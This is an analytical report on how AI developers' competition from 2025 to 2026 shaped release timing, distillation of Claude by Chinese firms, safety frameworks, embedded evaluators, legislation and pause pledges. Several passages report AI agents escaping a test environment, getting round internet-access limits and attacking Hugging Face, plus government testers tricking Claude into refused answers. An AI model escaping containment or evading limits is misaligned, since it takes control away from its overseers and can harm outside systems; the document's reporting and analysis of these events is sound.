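In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI then moved more people and computing power into its own coding product, Codex, and focused more on selling to businesses. Anthropic's release probably changed what OpenAI worked on as well as how fast it worked. Better coding agents can help with AI research, and Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill partly to general improvements in coding. Competition over coding tools may therefore also have made some dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

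The companies also watch each other's release dates. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, too close together for either company to have built its model in response to the other's. A company with a finished model can delay its release until a rival's announcement or bring it forward. This moves the public date by days or weeks but hardly changes how fast research advances, though rushing a release can shorten the last round of safety tests.

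Events close to a model's announcement can be mistaken for reactions to it. A newsletter article, *The Zero-Day Monster* (2026), says Mythos Preview prompted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share information about threats. But the article dates the first report of that arrangement to the day before Anthropic announced the model, and says the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

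OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. News of Mythos Preview had leaked in late March, but that still gave OpenAI only about four weeks, far too little time to train a frontier model. Mythos may have influenced the release date or the limits that OpenAI put on security work, but it can't explain why GPT-5.5 was good at attacking networks. Models that appeared months later, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could have been a response, but outsiders can't tell from the dates.

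### Copying a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers regularly do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When a company sells access to a model, a rival can distil that model through an ordinary customer account, although the company usually forbids it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges on some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite Anthropic's ban on commercial use in China. The accounts belonged to resellers' networks, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers.

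DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers, as the reward model does in RLHF. MiniMax mainly wanted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

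Anthropic released a better model, and within a day a competitor was using it to improve its own. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety organisation's release helped a rival move faster. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, but it has not published those records, so outsiders can't check the claim. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of Congress, saying that DeepSeek's employees had found ways round its restrictions.

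Anthropic gives no measurement of how much the copying helped. It says that distillation lets a company acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost, and that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has reasons to stress this, since it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and wants to protect its product. Fortune (2026) notes that it is hard to draw a line between such copying and standard industry practice.

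The amount of copying evidently doesn't determine how good the resulting model is. MiniMax had about four-fifths of the exchanges, but its M2.5 model, released in February 2026, scored 146.8 on the index, a level OpenAI had passed ten months earlier. Its next major model, M3, gained only one point by June. Moonshot had about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax and reached 157.3 in July. However, the index measures general ability, and MiniMax may have gained more in coding than its score shows.

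Copying mostly helps followers catch up with abilities that already exist, but it can also speed up development if the leaders hurry to restore their lead. Anthropic's share of the responsibility is limited, because a company that could not use Claude could have copied from OpenAI's or Google's models instead. According to *The Zero-Day Monster*, Google also reported a rise in attempts to copy from its models.

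### Trying to slow rivals down

Anthropic has responded by making copying harder. It says it has built classifiers that recognise copiers' patterns of requests, tightened checks on the kinds of account that copiers most often exploit, and shared technical signs of copying with other developers and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now exchange information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

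These measures are among the few attempts by safety organisations to slow particular rivals. If they work, they limit the spread of dangerous abilities, because a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. They also lengthen the lead of American developers. A longer lead could give them time for more safety testing, but the American companies would still be racing one another, and they have been only weeks apart.

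Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, which target the same rivals. It argues that these controls limit both ordinary training and copying, since copying on this scale also needs advanced chips. But a company that asks its government to restrict foreign competitors also benefits commercially, and the competitors' governments may respond by investing more in their own industry.

### Automated research and computing power

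A safety organisation can also speed up the race through its own research. Anthropic uses Claude to help develop later versions of Claude. It says it builds research agents because alignment needs far more work than people can do. But rivals who learn that a competitor has automated part of its research have a strong reason to do the same, whatever the competitor's purpose.

Computing power raises a similar problem. In 2026 Anthropic agreed a partnership with SpaceX that it said would substantially increase its computing capacity, and raised customers' usage limits for Claude. So one reason for such deals is to serve customers, and another is to gain the influence that Amodei expects a leading company to have.

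Large purchases of computing power don't necessarily make rivals faster. While chips are scarce, other developers can't use the capacity that Anthropic rents. Over several years, though, large orders encourage suppliers to build more factories and data centres, and every developer can buy the added capacity. The cost of frontier models also pushes a company further into commercial competition. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that a frontier model of that year would cost about $1 billion to train, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation.

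### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the safety organisations have replied that scaling was no secret. By the time Anthropic opened in 2021, OpenAI had published both the scaling laws and GPT-3, so Anthropic revealed little by training large models. This is a good defence of Anthropic as a company, but a weaker one of its founders, several of whom had done that work at OpenAI, which was also meant to make AI safe. The reply implies that the acceleration came from an earlier safety organisation, and it leaves open whether anyone else would have scaled up language models so soon.

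Another reply is that others had the means to build the technology. Amodei told Perrigo that it consists of simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". Google had the money, the transformer and LaMDA. But a company can have the means for years and still not act, and Google changed course because of another company's product. Something like ChatGPT would probably have appeared eventually, but the argument doesn't show when.

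Defenders of safety organisations that build such models point out that holding Claude back did not stop ChatGPT. Critics of restraint use the same fact to argue that a company gains nothing by waiting. But if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because it had heard of Claude. The episode is then evidence against building a model that rivals can hear about, but little evidence of what happens when a company never builds one. That outcome depends on whether OpenAI had other reasons to hurry, such as competition from Google.

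### Evidence that could settle the size of the effect

Companies have most of the missing evidence. OpenAI's planning documents from the autumn of 2022 would show whether it really planned to launch in March 2023 and what changed in November. With similar documents from each developer, a researcher could check whether, in the weeks after a rival's announcement, the developer changed when it planned to start training its next model, how much computing power it had set aside or how long it meant to test.

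An early product release doesn't necessarily mean that research sped up. Even if OpenAI launched ChatGPT three and a half months early, GPT-4 still came out in March 2023, the month officials had reportedly had in mind. The rumours of Claude may have started an investment boom early without making OpenAI's next model arrive any sooner. Measuring the effect on research therefore also requires tracking later models, including those from companies that reacted to the boom.

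To measure the effect of money, researchers would have to ask investors what they would otherwise have funded, and compare their answers with what they did when an AI company turned them down. Copying is easier to study because researchers can run an experiment. They could train two copies of an open-weight model with the same computing power, one of them partly on a stronger model's answers, and measure how much more ordinary training the other copy needs to catch up. Repeating this with different numbers of answers would show whether 150,000 exchanges save a developer days or months, and how much more time 13 million would save.

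## Have safety organisations made their rivals safer?

Even if Anthropic has made its rivals faster, it may have lowered the overall danger by making them more careful. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, he writes that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and may match its practices to compete for staff. He also thinks the public can oversee the industry better when companies publish detailed analyses of the risks.

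His most specific claim is about hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

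Amodei doesn't name the practice in any of these cases, so outsiders can't check whether a rival then changed anything. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that it could mislead rivals. People who want to work at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think they have to, and a rival may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. The rival might still adopt something useful, but it would have less reason to keep it after noticing the mistake.

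Amodei concedes that a race to the top also works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this against him, arguing that if a company can influence others from second place, the extra influence it gains by being first may not justify the extra speed.

### From company policies to state law

Frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, are a good test of Amodei's theory because it is easy to see who published one and when. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of its kind, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks.

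The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also asking for such policies. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks only after that request, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the month of the Seoul summit. Both might well have published similar policies without Anthropic.

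Government pressure explains the timing of these frameworks better than their content. Anthropic had announced its plan for such a framework in March 2023, well before Bletchley. Its rivals could have answered the British government with general principles, but like Anthropic they tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, so they probably took at least some of the design from Anthropic.

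OpenAI published its framework while GPT-4 was still the leading model, so at least one rival adopted Anthropic's best-known safety practice while Anthropic was behind. This is some evidence that a safety organisation can influence others without leading. But a framework was easy for developers to adopt in 2023, when no model had reached the levels that required the strictest safeguards.

California's SB 53 later made parts of these voluntary policies compulsory. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill as it stood in September 2025 would have required developers of highly capable models to publish their security policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers who broke the rules could face fines. Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, according to The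 Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for these laws. California's legislators had tried to regulate advanced AI with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which failed. The voluntary frameworks may have made the second attempt easier, since legislators could require something that several companies were already doing.

A law also binds companies that would never follow Anthropic's example. In June 2025 Amodei argued that legislation might become necessary because companies could lose their incentive to disclose risks as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. If he is right, competition for staff and reputation may not be enough to sustain these practices.

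Companies can also obey a law without following its spirit. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He doubts that Meta or xAI would find it hard to game any legal requirement for risk reports. By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. Citing Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, he called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can with aircraft.

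### Cheap practices and costly ones

It is harder to show that rivals have copied a particular technical safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by September OpenAI also had safeguards against biological misuse, and that government testers had helped it look for weaknesses in them.

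The dates are consistent with OpenAI having copied Anthropic's safeguard, but the companies could also have acted independently. Both were building models of similar ability, so they would have met the same danger at about the same time, and both had frameworks that required them to respond to it. If OpenAI took part of its framework from Anthropic, Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI's safeguard indirectly, even if OpenAI's engineers never looked at Anthropic's.

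Government testing before release also spread quickly, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly led. In the summer of 2024 Altman said OpenAI would give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports. Both companies signed agreements with the institute. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and found that people could trick it into giving answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes probably did more to spread this practice than any developer's example.

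Rivals have been slower to copy practices that reduce their sales or slow them down. Soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, and restricted only a separate version for security work. OpenAI could argue, though, that GPT-5.5 was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Anthropic tried a more demanding kind of restraint in November, when it postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so those releases don't show that Google refused to copy it. But Google knew by then that Amodei had asked the whole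 industry to slow down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to the access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. This is the clearest case of a rival responding to Anthropic's example, because Altman was answering a specific promise and used almost the same words.

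Seventeen days later President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have an internal team that checks its controls, an independent auditor or evaluator who tests them, and a board committee that makes sure any problems get fixed. The companies choose their own auditors and have no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. A company could meet these terms without giving any outsider the access an employee has.

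Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators quite different access. The table compares Anthropic's most extensive arrangement with one of OpenAI's four arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
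| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before the team has substantive talks with anyone else |
| Not available | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal messages on Slack, among other things |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

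METR's access to Anthropic has clearly improved. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's 2025 risk reports using internal documents that Anthropic chose to share, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Its team now has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

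The remaining gaps mostly protect trade secrets. Anthropic worries that details of its model architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the need is strong enough. METR's team can't show its work even to METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

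Anthropic did not offer these terms from the start. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. METR and the other evaluators may therefore deserve some of the credit for the standard Anthropic now sets.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than what Altman promised. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms for the other three organisations. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's safety tests and can't publish results about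 models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, the main purpose of the original idea. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

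OpenAI also had other reasons to let evaluators in. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and California sued the company the same week it announced the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. Anthropic's example evidently led Altman to make the promise within a day. Its influence on what OpenAI delivered two months later is less clear, because OpenAI might have done the same anyway after the attack.

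### Weaker copies and a low standard

A weak copy of a safety practice can still be useful. Apollo may find something at OpenAI that nobody inside had noticed, which it could not do without access. But OpenAI can also tell customers and legislators that independent experts are watching it. If that persuades them not to demand more, the weak copy could leave people less safe than if OpenAI had openly refused to adopt the practice. The evaluators' right to describe the limits of their access provides some protection against this.

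Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that even Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, developers will reach superintelligence sooner and somewhat better prepared, but still not prepared enough. Anthropic can also lower its standard, as it did when it removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

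Amodei answers that developers can make the risks very small through careful choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard the problem is. Spreading good practice is very valuable if careful engineering and testing can make superintelligence safe. If they can't, a rival that adopts all of Anthropic's practices will still build something it can't control. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would recognise its mistake in time to stop.

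Some politicians want to go much further than Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November proposals by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Others fear that Anthropic is asking for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI start-up, objects that rules for frontier developers would let established companies shut out new ones, and that nobody has explained how to control the regulators.

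### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results and let independent evaluators assess the models. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an immediate danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

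Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state rules on disclosing risks, third-party audits and reporting critical incidents. SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier, covers largely the same subjects. In June 2026 Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so much of the argument was about whether the draft was strong enough.

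Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's draft bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He accused the company of protecting its business and compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the House had introduced that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said that other frontier developers had done less, but he agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. The draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. Bullock also saw improvements, including better access to information for auditors.

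In defence of the weaker powers, Bullock argued that someone who cares about safety might still want to limit the government's powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic has some reason to fear this, since the US government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He said Anthropic had taken the damage threshold from Californian law, and that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised to narrow the override of state law. He also pointed out that, under the draft, a court could stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which even Mowshowitz considered a big improvement on earlier rules.

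The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. The attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. According to Cimino, the draft would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped and reached outside systems. But to block the model, the government would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was imminent.

Legislators may treat a proposal from the developer best known for safety as the most anyone could reasonably ask for, so Anthropic's example could hold standards down instead of raising them. Trading state laws for federal ones can still be reasonable, however. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making* in October 2025, Shakeel Hashim argued that safety advocates should accept a narrow override of state laws in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects. In his November essay, six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei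 wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, which is closer to what the critics wanted.

### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law, which protects competition, seldom prevents a company from independently copying another's safety practice. An agreement between companies is legally riskier. If the leading developers jointly promised to delay their next models, a court might see a conspiracy between competitors to limit supply.

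Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways developers could help one another, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment in a 2025 pilot, and the Frontier Model Forum already has an arrangement for sharing information. But such cooperation can raise legal questions about whether developers are limiting output, dividing up a market or exchanging commercially sensitive information.

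Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even where their plan would be legal. Until 2024, American regulators had joint guidelines which recognised that competitors sometimes need to work together. That year, Anthropic asked the government to explain what kinds of cooperation on safety the law allows. Felstead proposes clearer official guidance or new legislation to protect cooperation that serves the public. In November 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered developers legal advice on such cooperation.

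Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination on speed would be "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that set the same limits for everyone would remove much of the difficulty, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. It could also set stricter limits than a company is likely to accept alone. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later models, while the law Amodei proposes would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

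## Do promises to hold back survive competition?

Several safety organisations have promised to slow down, or even give up their place in the race, if AI became too dangerous. A company gives up little by making such a promise, but it may have to give up a great deal to keep it later, when rivals are close and investors expect growth.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in its charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The charter expressed concern that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other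 project succeeding within two years.

Keeping this promise could make a race much safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two of three equal teams merge, the risk of disaster can fall from 67 to 50 per cent. But OpenAI left itself to judge which projects shared its values and how close they were to succeeding. It also wrote in the same charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that works to stay ahead will seldom have to acknowledge that another project is about to finish first, so it will seldom have to act on the promise.

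There is no public record of OpenAI using the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman.

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in them of the old charter's promise to step aside for another project. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The old charter was still on its website in June, and the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, lists the promise among those that survived the restructuring. OpenAI has therefore never openly withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

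### What Anthropic told people about the frontier

Anthropic's early assurances are harder to establish because it gave them in conversation. During the argument over Claude 3 in March 2024, Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic was committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best models.

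Anthropic never published a promise in those words. In 2023 it published a weaker statement, that it did not want to speed up progress. A listener could easily have mistaken a description of current policy for a lasting commitment, or Amodei may have said more in private than the company would put in writing, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

Anthropic no longer acts like a company that stays slightly behind its competitors. It has set several records on Epoch AI's index since Claude 3, and in autumn 2026 it said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes.

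### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise, made publicly and in fairly precise terms in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them.

A later version of the policy had an escape clause, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent ones reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

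In February 2026 Anthropic changed the condition, saying it would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of a rival that takes similar precautions, and its next model could help someone design a new kind of pandemic virus. The old policy required Anthropic to have its safeguards ready before continuing, but the new one lets it continue without them if it decides that a month is not a significant lead. Since the leading developers have often been only weeks apart, the promise to delay may seldom apply.

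Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors pressed ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the pledge, argued for the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and that a company does better with ambitious public goals.

Gan's model of the race gives Kaplan some support. In it, a company that slows down alone achieves only about 27 per cent of what a common rule would. Kaplan's reason also raises the question of why Anthropic made the promise at all, since it was already warning about competitive races in 2023. Mowshowitz offers a charitable answer: Anthropic went first so that others would follow, and when they didn't, the honest course was to say so. If that was the plan, he thinks Anthropic should have made the condition clear from the start.

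Even some of Anthropic's critics think it was right to drop the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" for a company with Anthropic's aims, but said that people who break promises should still be held to account. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between the pledge and a new model. He objects that others had relied on the pledge, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder, both between developers and with governments.

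This harm could be large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, each company holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. An offer to stop if others stop works only if the others believe it, and a company that has withdrawn one promise under competitive pressure is harder to believe. However, critics can't show that a particular agreement failed because of the change. Anthropic would also have lost credibility by keeping a pledge on paper that nobody expected it to honour.

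Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published goals and target dates, which it hopes will push its own teams to cooperate. By early May, about ten weeks after the new policy took effect, it had changed two of the goals. It moved a target for experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more basic security work. It also dropped a planned goal on data retention, after finishing a report on the subject, because it thought other internal processes would be enough. It explained both decisions publicly, and it published proposals for policymakers in June, ahead of a July target. The goals may well help a company organise work it is willing to do, but they can't hold it to that work if it would rather do something else.

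### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week that it weakened its pledge, Anthropic kept to another position, though doing so carried much greater immediate risk. It had supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir since late 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Axios reports that within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

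Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law. By October the two sides were evidently on better terms. Amodei had signed the White House Accord and wrote that he did not want to "re-ignite conflict" over the episode.

The Pentagon got a frontier model from OpenAI almost at once, so in the short run Anthropic's refusal mainly changed the supplier. Whether it also changed what the military can do depends on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. After a public backlash, Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance.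 It might not have done so if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The work is classified, so outsiders can't compare what OpenAI's models do for the military with what Claude would have done.

Some of the commercial effects favoured Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, and Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT. By April investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, as much as OpenAI. Amodei could not have counted on this in February, and he says the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future. Other developers may conclude from the episode either that the public rewards a refusal or that the government punishes it.

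The two decisions also seem inconsistent. Anthropic stopped promising to pause partly because others would carry on regardless, yet it refused the Pentagon's requests even though others would fulfil them. One possible explanation is that a company that turns down a customer remains as capable as before, while stopping its research would let every rival pass it. Another is that a company may refuse to do something wrong itself even if its refusal doesn't prevent the result. But anyone who accepts that second reason for autonomous weapons needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to training a model without adequate safeguards.

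### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI was the first leading developer to slow its training in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to release. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, run more simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, while smaller runs continued.

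The attack on Hugging Face was only part of the reason for the pause. Early tests also suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Altman said the pause was in line with the company's commitment to step in when capabilities began to outpace safety. OpenAI therefore acted on a published promise, but only after a serious accident, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

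In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a better flagship model, and may have got a safer one.

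OpenAI's rivals kept announcing and releasing models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. In October and November Google released a series of Gemini models. One of them, Gemini Neon, impressed many early users, whose comments Mowshowitz collected. OpenAI's customers therefore had several good alternatives while it was slowing down, though the release dates don't show that anyone sped up to exploit its pause.

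### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January for its next frontier model, so that it could better protect the model's weights against theft and improve the model's alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

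Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic slowed down without a new accident of its own to explain. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay in a technology newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

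The same essay supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and penalties. METR's team inside Anthropic may also be able to see the training schedule, but checking the delay is not a stated part of its job.

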